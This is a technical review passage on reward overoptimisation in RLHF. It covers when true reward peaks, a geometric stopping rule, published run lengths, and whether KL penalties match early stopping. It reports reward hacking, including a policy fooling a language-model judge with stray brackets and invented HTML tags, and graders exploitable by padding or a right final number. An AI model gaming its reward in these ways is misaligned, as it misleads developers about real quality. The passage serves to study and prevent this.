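The true reward therefore peaks when, among the answers the policy currently gives, those with higher scores are no longer better on average. Here that happens at $t\approx 2.8$. Khalaf and colleagues derive the same condition for a version of best-of-n that picks one of the $n$ responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. Independent noise can't cause a fall under this update, because the covariance in the formula then equals the variance of the true reward, which is never negative.

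Unlike this calculation, real policy gradient can reinforce an answer only after sampling it. At a probability of one in a thousand, the long, wrong answer would appear in about 39% of batches of 500 responses, so the flaw would probably spread more slowly at first than in the table.

Khalaf and colleagues produced the same kind of decline with best-of-n. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward for all but the highest-scoring responses. Among those, the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose. As $n$ increased, the true reward of the selected response rose and then fell. When the flaw affected only the top 5% of responses, the softer random selection gave about 10% more true reward than strict best-of-n from about $n=50$ onwards. With 50 samples, the chance of drawing at least one response from that 5% is 92%.

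Besides a rise followed by a fall, Khalaf and colleagues describe true-reward curves that rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall before they rise. They state a theorem that the curve turns at most once for a class of methods that includes best-of-n and the update above, whatever the true reward. This claim is too strong, as adding a fourth answer to the egg example shows. Suppose that answer has an initial probability of one in a million, a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 3. The true reward then falls from 0.84 to about 0.12 near $t=6.5$ and climbs again towards 1. Further training can therefore reverse a decline, but a team would have no reason to count on it.

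### The geometric account

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for the fall in true reward, without reference to noise or training data. It considers reinforcement learning in general, where an agent moves between states by taking actions. The paper describes each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each list is a point in space, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. The policies at its corners never act at random.

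A policy's average reward is a linear function of its point, so each reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree. They rank all policies identically if the angle is zero. A step straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward as long as the angle is below 90°.

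The true reward can start to fall when the path of steepest ascent hits a face of the solid and has to continue along it. These faces exist because of constraints such as the rule that no probability can fall below zero. For example, on a flat map where the proxy rises towards the east and the true reward rises fastest 60° north of east, a path due east gains half a unit of true reward per unit of distance. If the path meets a wall running south-east and follows it, each unit of distance still adds about 0.71 units of proxy reward but now loses about 0.26 units of true reward. If the wall ran north-east instead, both rewards would keep rising.

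Each new face changes the direction again, and the proxy gains less and less per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues, and is less likely to fall if the angle is small. The egg example has the same structure. The policy first replaces vague answers, which raises both rewards. As the probability of vague answers approaches zero, the remaining way to raise the proxy is to replace correct answers.

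Karwowski and colleagues tested this account on small simulated tasks, including grid navigation and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. They drew true rewards at random and built proxies at various angles from them. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. In separate runs, the true reward tended to peak earlier and fall further when the proxy was at a larger angle, although the correlations were modest.

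### A stopping rule with a guarantee

The geometry leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose a team knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. At each step, it divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance between the old and new occupancy measures. It stops before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert .$$

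Here $J_1$ is the average proxy reward, $\eta_i$ is the occupancy measure of policy $\pi_i$, and $\lVert R_1\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's reward vector after removing any part that doesn't distinguish between policies. In terms of angles, the run has to stop when its direction differs from the proxy's by more than $90°-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 60°, as on the map, the run can turn by at most 30°, so it would stop at the wall, which forces a turn of 45°. If $\theta$ is 30°, it could follow the wall safely, because every true reward within 30° of the proxy would still rise.

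If the bound on the angle is correct, the true reward never falls before the run stops. If the proxy's gains per unit of distance also shrink steadily, as they do under steepest ascent, the rule stops the run at the policy with the highest worst-case true reward. Otherwise, it may stop at a worse point but still prevents a fall. If the real angle is larger than the bound, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

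The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smallest in the random environments, where the median was about 0.1%, and largest in a task where the agent has to avoid falling off a cliff. The rule loses reward because it stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even if most would keep rising. Since the true reward fell in only about a fifth of the cases, the rule often stopped runs that could safely have continued. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

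They also suggest using the rule to decide when to gather more information about the true reward. At the stopping point, the team would pay for expert judgements, use them to improve the proxy and tighten the bound, and then resume training. They prove that this process ends at the best policy if the angle shrinks to zero.

The rule is much harder to apply to a language model because the states are all the possible beginnings of a response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. A team could estimate the occupancy measure from samples, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that such estimates may require a lot of computation and be noisy.

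The bound on the angle is a more basic obstacle. The researchers could use the exact angle in their experiments because they had created both rewards. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that others could estimate it from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. But the angle depends equally on every response, including those that the policy almost never gives. In the egg example it is 120°, even though the two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 over the initial policy's answers. At that angle the rule can't guarantee even the first step, so a team that insisted on the guarantee would never start training, even though training until $t=3$ would have doubled the true reward. If the team instead estimated the angle from the initial policy's samples, it would rarely see the long, wrong answer and would probably choose a bound that is far too small.

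## How long do published runs last, and why do their authors stop there?

The published runs compared here make between one and about eight passes over their prompts. Teams that explain the length of a run mostly say further training brought no gain or made the run unstable, and few mention overoptimisation.

Razin and colleagues attribute the common practice of training for only a few epochs to reward hacking, and they cite three papers as examples of the practice: the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues; *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which compares the two methods on an open 13B model called TÜLU 2; and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), which argues that simpler methods such as RLOO can replace PPO. All three teams kept their runs short, but they give reasons other than reward hacking.

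The table also includes Razin and colleagues' own main runs and the PPO stage of Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models that Meta released in 2023.

| Run | Training prompts | Length | Passes over the prompts | Reason for the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 31,000 | 500 steps of 512 responses | about 8 | longer training did not help |
| Llama 2-Chat (PPO) | unknown | 200–400 steps of 512 responses | unknown | evaluations on held-out prompts |
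| Ivison and colleagues, main runs | 61,000 | about 950 steps of 64 responses | 1 | no gain after one epoch, occasional collapse |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, Pythia, summaries | 116,000 | 600 steps, batch size 512 | 1.3 or 2.6 | none given |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, Pythia, dialogue | 112,000 | 393 steps, batch size 512 | 0.9 or 1.8 | none given |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, Llama, dialogue | 112,000 | 2 epochs, batch size 2,048 | 2 | taken from an earlier paper |
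| Razin and colleagues, main runs | 8,284 | 6 epochs by the software's count | about 3 | common practice |

All of these runs used learned reward models. The figures for the Pythia runs are estimates. Ahmadian and colleagues made two updates on each batch, so a "step" could mean a whole batch of 512 or one update on half of it. The estimates also assume that the batch size counts prompts.

Epochs are a poor way to compare the lengths of these runs. Razin and colleagues trained for three times as many epochs as Ivison and colleagues, but their policy generated fewer responses, about 50,000 compared with 61,000, because their prompt set was much smaller. Even within one project, one-epoch runs can differ greatly in length. Ivison and colleagues found that training needed about 900 updates to converge, and one epoch on their main dataset was slightly longer than that. They also trained on 20,465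 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, but one epoch on that set was only about 320 updates.

InstructGPT's run was the longest by most measures. It made eight updates per step, or 4,000 in all, while the Llama 2-Chat runs made between 1,600 and 3,200. Its learning rate was also higher. The lowest rate OpenAI's team tried was $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, while Llama 2-Chat, TÜLU 2 and the policies in *Back to Basics* all trained at $10^{-6}$. The comparison is rough because the batch sizes and KL penalties also differed.

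### Gains that flatten

Ouyang and colleagues reported that training their 1.3B model on more than 256,000 responses did not help. They left open whether longer runs would help with larger models or more prompts. Gao and colleagues later found that their 6B policy moved a shorter KL distance than their 1.2B policy in the same number of steps, which suggests that larger models might benefit from longer runs.

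Ivison and colleagues report a similar plateau. In pilot experiments they trained for up to three epochs and saw no improvement after the first, so they used one epoch throughout.

A plateau is hard to tell apart from mild overoptimisation. Under the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to runs without a KL penalty, the gain in true reward is about 94% of its maximum at both 0.68 and 1.36 times the best number of steps. A team that doubled its run from the first point to the second would measure no change and conclude that the gains had levelled off, although the true reward had peaked in between and begun to fall. Only an evaluation partway through would reveal the peak. A report that longer training did not help is therefore compatible with Razin and colleagues' explanation but doesn't confirm it.

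### Instability

Some runs break down suddenly instead of slowly getting worse. Ivison and colleagues found that training beyond one epoch occasionally made a run collapse. Going over each batch more than once also destabilised training, so they used a single inner epoch. For OpenAI's 1.3B and 6B models, every PPO run with a learning rate above about $8\times10^{-6}$ diverged unless the team mixed pretraining text into the updates.

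Collapse differs from overoptimisation in that it can happen even when the reward model has no flaws. It is also easier to notice, because proxy reward usually falls when a policy collapses but keeps rising during overoptimisation.

Researchers can often fix instability without shortening the run. To save time, Ivison and colleagues tried generating responses to 512 prompts at once and then making eight updates on 64 responses each. By the later updates, the policy had changed since generating the responses, and training became severely unstable. The team traced the problem to PPO's baseline network, which wasn't learning fast enough to give reliable advantages. They solved it by recomputing the probabilities and baselines before every update. Shortening the run instead would have left the cause in place and given up any improvement from the later steps.

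### Cost

PPO is slow because the policy has to generate every response. Generation took more than 95% of the training time in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, and one epoch with a 13B policy and a 13B reward model took about 60 hours. Three epochs would have taken about a week. For the 70B version of Llama 2-Chat, each step took around 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 steps lasted between 18 and 37 hours.

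These costs are a good reason not to train longer than necessary, but they don't explain why Ivison and colleagues stopped after one epoch. With larger batches, the stabilised version of their training finished in 12 hours and averaged 61.1 across their benchmarks, compared with 61.7 for the 60-hour version. Generating four responses to each prompt, in batches of 256 prompts, raised the score to 61.4 but took 32 hours. The team chose the 60-hour version for all other experiments. Since they were willing to train five times as long for 0.6 points, they would probably have run a second epoch if it had brought a similar gain.

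### Abilities that fade

A policy can get worse at some tasks while it improves at what the reward measures. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered their models' scores on several public benchmarks, including SQuADv2, which consists of questions about passages, some of which can't be answered from the passage. With no examples in the prompt, the 175B GPT-3 model scored 64.3 out of 100 on SQuADv2, and the version trained with PPO scored 43.7.

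To limit the damage, the team mixed pretraining text into the PPO updates, using eight pretraining examples for every response. This brought the SQuADv2 score back up to 59.9 but doubled the training time. The team then tested whether the mix would still work in a longer run by training the 1.3B model on 512,000 responses, twice the usual number, with three random seeds. On SQuADv2 and DROP, a reading benchmark that requires some arithmetic, the model started ahead of GPT-3 and gradually fell slightly below it. This is the clearest evidence in the InstructGPT work that a longer run harms the model, in this case by weakening abilities the reward model was not meant to measure.

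Meta's developers had a similar problem with successive versions of Llama 2-Chat. They trained the third version only on responses from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poetry. They corrected this by adding the best responses from all the earlier versions to the training data. The decline built up over several rounds of training, so limiting the length of each round might not have prevented it.

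The most detailed record of how different abilities change during a run comes from Ivison and colleagues. They trained their best model, which used a 70B reward model, for three epochs instead of one and tested it along the way:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Course over three epochs |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count | best after about half an epoch, then falls |
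| GSM8k | school mathematics problems | best after about one epoch, then falls |
| MMLU | factual knowledge | roughly unchanged |
| AlpacaEval 2 | quality of answers, as judged by GPT-4 | still rising at the end |

No single stopping point is best for all four benchmarks. A team would train for three epochs or more if it looked only at AlpacaEval 2, but would stop at half an epoch if it cared most about following exact instructions. Ivison and colleagues compromised on one epoch. Their finding that longer training brought no improvement evidently refers to overall performance, since one benchmark did keep improving.

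The rise on AlpacaEval 2 deserves less weight than the falls. GPT-4 judges that benchmark and also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so the judge and the reward model probably share biases. Ivison and colleagues found that weakening the KL penalty, which lets the policy optimise the reward further, also raised AlpacaEval 2 scores while lowering mathematics scores. They warn against relying only on benchmarks judged by a language model.

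The drops in IFEval and GSM8k scores have at least two possible causes. The reward model may have given high scores to responses that ignored an instruction or contained an arithmetic mistake, which would be overoptimisation. Or the training prompts may have exercised these skills so rarely that the policy lost them while learning other things, even if the reward model scored every response correctly. Stopping early limits the loss in both cases, but a better reward model would help only in the first.

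### Overoptimisation

Of the teams in the first table, Meta's came closest to early stopping based on monitoring. The developers trained for 200 to 400 steps and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. How much this protected against overoptimisation depends on what they measured. If they used the reward model's own scores, the evaluations could have detected a collapse or a plateau but not reward hacking.

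The developers did take a separate precaution against overoptimisation. They scored their models with a second, more general reward model, trained on a variety of open preference datasets, and checked whether its scores diverged from those of the first. They reported that they had "not yet observed any such divergence".

They suggest that their repeated updates may have helped. As training went on, they collected new human comparisons, trained better reward models and produced five successive versions of the policy. Annotators compared responses from the latest models, so each new reward model learned from the kind of response the policy had recently begun to write. This addresses the cause of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues considered most important, which is that the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. It also means that no policy trained for long against a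 single, ageing reward model.

The absence of divergence is weaker evidence about PPO, because the developers didn't use PPO until the fourth version. Before then, they fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring of several responses to each prompt. They then added PPO only as a short stage after this fine-tuning. The second reward model could also have missed any flaw it shared with the first, as in Bai and colleagues' experiments with two halves of a dataset.

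Ivison and colleagues say they ran three epochs to study further training and possible overoptimisation, but they attribute stopping after one epoch to the lack of improvement and occasional collapses. Ahmadian and colleagues say they did not study overoptimisation and leave it to future work.

### Lengths copied from earlier work

Some papers take their run length from an earlier paper and state no other reason for it. For their Llama experiments, Ahmadian and colleagues used the same batch size and two epochs as Dong and colleagues, who had introduced a competing method called RAFT. This is sensible when comparing methods, because each gets the same amount of training. But it doesn't establish how long a policy can safely train, and the same settings may not suit a different reward model or learning rate.

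Razin and colleagues in turn justify the length of their runs by common practice, citing three papers, including the one by Ahmadian and colleagues. A run length can become customary in this way without anyone testing the alternatives. Of the three papers, only the InstructGPT paper and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* describe trying longer runs.

*Back to Basics* also uses a procedure that gives little protection against overoptimisation. For each run, Ahmadian and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest reward on test prompts, scored by the same reward model used in training. This avoids selecting a checkpoint after a collapse, but it can still select one whose score rose through reward hacking. By contrast, OpenAI's team trained PPO models for a fixed length at different learning rates and chose the final ones by human ratings, a measure the policies had not trained on.

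### Rewards that a program checks

The case for a short run is weaker when the reward comes from a program instead of a learned model. In mathematics, for example, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution, and in coding it can run tests. A longer explanation then earns nothing extra unless it leads to a correct answer, so a policy can't raise its score by exploiting a reward model's bias toward length or confidence.

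A program can still reward the wrong thing. Ivison and colleagues mark GSM8k by taking the last number in a response as its answer. This works well for evaluation, but as a training reward it would give full marks to a wrong derivation that ended in the right number. A policy could also pad its response to meet an IFEval instruction to write more than 400 words. If people want sound reasoning or concise writing, these checks are only proxies, and with enough training a policy could learn to exploit the difference. The difference is smaller than with a learned reward model, however, and a developer can find it by reading the program.

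When answers can be checked, a team can also use early stopping as in supervised learning, by setting aside problems with known solutions and measuring the share that the policy solves.

Even with an error-free reward, gains still flatten because RLOO and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt. If all the responses are correct, or all are wrong, the comparison favours none of them. Suppose the policy generates eight responses to each problem. When it solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight will be correct in 43% of batches. At 99%, that rises to 92%, and the problem contributes almost nothing to further learning. A long run therefore needs a supply of problems that the policy solves only some of the time.

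The other reasons for stopping still apply. Generation is at least as slow, and training can still become unstable. A score for correct mathematics does not measure whether the policy can still write well or answer questions about a passage, so abilities outside the checked tasks can decline, as they did in InstructGPT.

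## Does a KL penalty do the same job as stopping early?

A KL penalty and early stopping both keep the policy near its starting point. With a penalty, the policy settles where moving further would raise the penalty by more than the reward, while early stopping simply ends training. In an idealised version of policy gradient, the two produce the same policy. Gao and colleagues found that they had nearly the same effect in practice. In more recent experiments with learned reward models, however, a penalty improved the policy even when the researchers also stopped early.

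### Gao and colleagues' penalty experiment

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2B policy against a 1.2B proxy with several strengths of KL penalty. Policies that had moved the same KL distance had the same gold reward, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner but never lifted it above the curve of the unpenalised run, so the team described the effect as "akin to early stopping".

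In Gao and colleagues' experiments, runs with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward at a given KL distance than runs without one, but no measurable gain in gold reward. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two rewards, the team trained without it in all their other experiments. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance but may take more training steps. Gao and colleagues' measurements don't support the claim about overoptimisation.

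The difference in proxy reward also means that the two methods produced different policies. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a study of how to use language models safely as predictors, that equal rewards don't determine how a policy generalises. A penalised policy and an early-stopped one could score equally well in the experiment and still behave differently on unfamiliar prompts.

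Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters such as the learning rate. They also note that PPO's objective implicitly penalises distance from a recent version of the policy. This slows the drift from the initial policy, so even their runs without an explicit KL penalty were somewhat restrained. The implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit one, and they don't know why.

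### The ideal case

Suppose the policy is simply a table of probabilities, one for each possible response to a prompt, and training can change each entry separately. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the quantity to maximise can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda),\qquad \pi_\lambda(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}.$$

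Here $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $r$ is the proxy reward and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The term $\lambda\log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL distance is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi_\lambda$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also gives this optimum in closed form. Hubinger and colleagues describe the optimum as a Bayesian update, in which the initial policy is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence and the penalty sets the weight of that evidence.

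Now take away the penalty and train with natural policy gradient. Ordinary policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far the weights move, while natural policy gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change. On a table, *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the update as

$$\pi_{k+1}(y)\propto\pi_k(y)\,e^{\eta A_k(y)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A_k(y)$ the advantage. The baseline subtracted from each score is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. Each step therefore multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\eta r(y)}$ before rescaling. After $k$ steps, with $t=k\eta$, this gives the update from the example about boiling an egg:

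$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}.$$

The policy at time $t$ is the penalised optimum if $t=1/\lambda$. A run stopped at $t=4$ gives the same policy as a run with a penalty of 0.25 trained to convergence. In the egg example, where the true reward peaked at $t\approx2.8$, the best penalty would be about 0.36.

A penalised run also follows the same path, but more slowly. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) and *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) give closed forms for its steps. Each step multiplies a power of the initial policy by a power of the current one and by an exponential of the reward. On the table, every policy along the way therefore has the form $\pi_0(y)e^{s\,r(y)}$, rescaled. With small steps,

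$$s=\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 0.25, $s$ can approach 4 but never pass it. An unpenalised run reaches $s=4$ at $t=4$, when the penalised run has reached only 2.5. The penalised run reaches 3.8 at $t=12$ and is just below 4 at $t=24$, by which time the unpenalised run has reached 24. In this ideal case, the penalty slows training and doesn't produce a better policy, but it greatly reduces the harm from training too long.

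A shared path would explain why the gold reward depended only on KL distance, because the distance grows steadily along the path and so each distance corresponds to one policy. But each distance would then also correspond to one proxy reward, and in Gao and colleagues' experiment the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised runs at the same distance. The ideal path has the highest proxy reward possible at each distance, so the unpenalised runs must have departed from it.

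### Why PPO strays from the ideal path

A language model computes the probabilities of all its responses from the same weights, so an update that improves answers about cooking may also change the tone of answers about tax. Some of these side effects add to the KL distance without affecting the reward. A KL penalty creates pressure to undo them, which is absent from an unpenalised run.

Penalised runs probably had a higher proxy reward at the same distance mostly because of flaws in the reward model. If the penalty had only removed wasted movement, the gold reward should have risen as well, but it did not. Penalised runs need more steps to cover the same distance, which gives them more opportunity to find such flaws.

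The type of gradient also matters. Even with a tabular policy, ordinary policy gradient scales each response's update by its current probability. A response with a probability of one in a thousand moves only a thousandth as fast as it would under natural policy gradient with the same step size, so rare responses, good or bad, gain probability more slowly. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that PPO approximates natural policy gradient if it uses a KL penalty towards the previous policy. The common version of PPO clips its objective instead, and both versions must estimate advantages from a limited number of samples.

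*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports a run that clearly departed from the ideal path, on which the KL distance never shrinks. In this run, the distance grew too large and then shrank as training converged, so the plot of reward against distance was hook-shaped. A rule that ends training the first time the KL distance crosses a threshold could stop such a run too early.

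*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) provides a further test using "reference resets", which periodically replace the initial policy in the penalty with the current one. Each round then penalises only the distance moved since the last reset. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the probabilities by another $e^{r/\lambda}$, so four rounds with a penalty of 1 give the same policy as one run with a penalty of 0.25. A team could get the same result by using a weaker penalty or by stopping early.

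In practice, no weaker penalty matched the resets. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using GRPO and an 8B gold reward model. The gold model scored the Pythia 1B policy's summaries above the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed penalty and 78.1% with resets. Two of the other three policies also improved, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B stayed about the same. They attribute the gains to the long rounds between resets. Late in a round, after the proxy reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses.

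KL distance is also a poor guide to where a reward model is reliable, because two policies can be equally far from the initial one and differ in how accurately the reward model scores them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested several penalty strengths and found that the gold reward rose consistently only near the initial policy. The paper's own method, which keeps the policy to responses like those in the reward model's training data, avoided overoptimisation at larger distances.

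### Recent experiments with learned rewards

Whether developers keep the penalty depends largely on the kind of reward. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training reasoning models, drops the penalty because such models have to move far from their starting point. To avoid reward hacking, the system also has a program check the answers instead of using a learned reward model. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty too, while those of Kimi K2 kept it for stability.

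Training with a learned reward model still usually includes a KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as a typical part of RLHF, used because the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) states that the penalty significantly reduces reward hacking but also limits what the policy can learn.

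Ackermann and colleagues compared early-stopped runs with and without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 policies on AlpacaFarm instructions, using a reward model based on the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano, which also judged the results. They stopped each run according to its win rate during training. They also tested their own alternative to the penalty, gradient regularisation, which favours policies whose proxy reward changes little when the weights change slightly, on the idea that reward hacks tend to be narrow peaks in the score.

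The team also trained policies on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The reward came either from a program that checked the answers or from a small language model that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives test accuracy for these two rewards and win rates for the learned reward model.

| Reward | Policy size | Before policy gradient | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
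|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

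With the learned reward model, combining a KL penalty with early stopping beat early stopping alone by 4 to 9 percentage points. For the smallest policy, early stopping alone brought no improvement. This is the most direct evidence that the two methods are not interchangeable. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because the team tuned its strength for each policy size. Only the 1.5B results cover more than one reward model.

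The result probably conflicts with Gao and colleagues' partly because of the algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues made a single update on each batch, so their runs had no equivalent of PPO's implicit restraint, which left more room for an explicit penalty to help. This would fit Gao and colleagues' warning about hyperparameters.

The results with a language model as judge are less informative about early stopping. Without a penalty, the 1.5B policy ended at 1.9%, far below where it began, so even the untrained policy would have been a better choice. In the corresponding 0.5B run, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and its accuracy peaked early. An earlier checkpoint would have closed at least part of the gap with the penalised runs.

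### If the reward model were nearly perfect

If penalised runs always earn more proxy reward at the same KL distance, Gao and colleagues' result can't hold for every reward model. With a perfect reward model, the proxy reward is the true reward, so any extra proxy reward is a real improvement. As reward models get better, a penalised run should begin to outperform an unpenalised run stopped at the same distance.

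The argument depends on where the extra proxy reward comes from. If the penalty removes wasted movement, its advantage should persist with a better reward model and become a real advantage. If the extra reward comes from flaws in the proxy, it should shrink as those flaws disappear, and the penalty and early stopping would remain equivalent. Flaws are the more likely source in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because none of the extra proxy reward showed up in the gold reward. But they varied the penalty with only one size of proxy, so their results don't show what happens as the proxy improves.

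The mathematics results give little support to the idea that a penalty becomes more useful as the reward gets more accurate. When a program checked the answers, the penalty made almost no difference for the 1.5B policy and lowered the 0.5B policy's score by about 8 points. It helped only when the reward came from the less reliable judge. These results don't refute the idea, because they compare policies after training, not at equal KL distances. A proper test would repeat Gao and colleagues' experiment with increasingly accurate proxies and compare the gold rewards at equal KL distances.

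### When a small distance offers no protection

KL penalties and KL thresholds both rely on the assumption that a policy close to its starting point can't exploit the reward model much. Kwa and colleagues prove that this assumption fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then gain an arbitrarily large proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance, with almost no gain in true reward.

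For example, suppose the probability that a response from the initial policy scores above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for any $x$ of at least 1, and that errors cause the extreme scores. Only one response in a billion scores above 1,000. If the policy raises the total probability of these responses to 1%, its average score rises by about 15 points, but its KL distance from the initial policy is only 0.15 nats. Raising the total probability of responses that score above 10,000 to 0.1% also increases the average by about 15 points, and the distance is then 0.02 nats. If scores were normally distributed, a distance of 0.15 nats could raise the average by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

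The policy behaves as before at least 99% of the time, so its ordinary responses are no better. A penalty of 1 would subtract only 0.15 points from the 15-point gain, and a threshold of 10 nats would not stop the run. The ideal equivalence does not help either, because with truly heavy-tailed scores the total $Z$ is infinite for every $\lambda$. There is then no penalised optimum, and no positive $t$ is small enough to be safe. If response length is limited, scores have a maximum, but the problem remains if that maximum is extreme enough.

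Holding the policy at a fixed KL distance might not preserve quality either. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits errors and how extreme those errors are. Once the errors are extreme, the policy loses less proxy reward by giving up some quality than by exploiting errors less often. They think the true reward would probably end up near its starting level, though they don't prove this.

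The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. In the example, if a run sampled 256,000 responses from the initial policy, as many as InstructGPT's run used, there would be only about a 1 in 4,000 chance that any of them scored above 1,000. Without such a response, policy gradient could only move towards extreme scores gradually, through less extreme ones.

The rewards from current reward models also don't appear to be heavy-tailed. Besides sampling ordinary responses, Kwa and colleagues used an adversarial search to find text that Starling 7B-alpha scored highly. The best text they found was so unlikely under Llama 7B-chat that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from that model. The average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

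Developers can prevent this failure by setting upper and lower limits on the reward, but these limits can distort the goal if true quality also has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if its reward stopped falling once losses reached a certain size.

### Choosing a penalty or a stopping point

A team has to choose the strength of a penalty before the run, but it can choose a stopping point afterwards from saved checkpoints. Comparing five penalties takes five runs, or 300 hours if each is as long as Ivison and colleagues' 60-hour run. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) used a separate run for each penalty and measured the reward and KL distance at the end. In the ideal case, checkpoints from a single unpenalised run at $t=1$, 2, 4 and 8 would give the same policies as penalties of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and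 0.125.

The right penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. In the ideal case, doubling every score has the same effect on the final policy as halving $\lambda$, so a value that worked with one reward model may be too low or too high for another. Some teams adjust the penalty during the run to keep the KL distance near a target, but choosing that target raises the same problem as choosing a stopping distance.

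Early stopping requires someone to evaluate the checkpoints by something other than the proxy reward, but a KL penalty limits the policy even when nobody is measuring its true quality. The penalty also slows optimisation, so stopping late does less damage.

Teams can use both a KL penalty and early stopping, as Ackermann and colleagues did. In the ideal case, a team can correct for a penalty that is too weak by using an earlier checkpoint, but further training can't correct for one that is too strong, because the policy never gets past $1/\lambda$. This suggests that a team that saves and evaluates checkpoints should prefer a penalty that is slightly too weak.

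## How can a team tell when to stop?

A team can find a good stopping point only by measuring something that training doesn't directly raise. Karwowski and colleagues' rule doesn't require measuring quality, but it relies on a bound that nobody can reliably estimate for a language model. The available signals range from human comparisons, which are expensive but independent of the reward model, to statistics that take almost no effort to compute but are weak evidence of quality.

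### Why the training curves don't show the peak

A team can't tell from the proxy reward alone when the true reward peaks, because the proxy reward's curve doesn't depend on the true reward. In the example about boiling an egg, the initial probabilities and the reward model's scores fully determine the policy's path. If the long answer were excellent, with a true reward of 2 instead of −1, the proxy reward would follow exactly the same curve, but the true reward would rise throughout.

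Under the idealised update in that example, the slope of the proxy reward equals the variance of the scores over the policy's current responses:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r]=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(r).$$

A variance is never negative, so the proxy reward never falls. Its slope shrinks to about 0.11 shortly after the true reward peaks, then more than doubles by $t=6$ as answers that are long and wrong come to dominate. On a chart, the run would seem to level off and then start improving faster. The proxy reward on held-out prompts has the same limitation.

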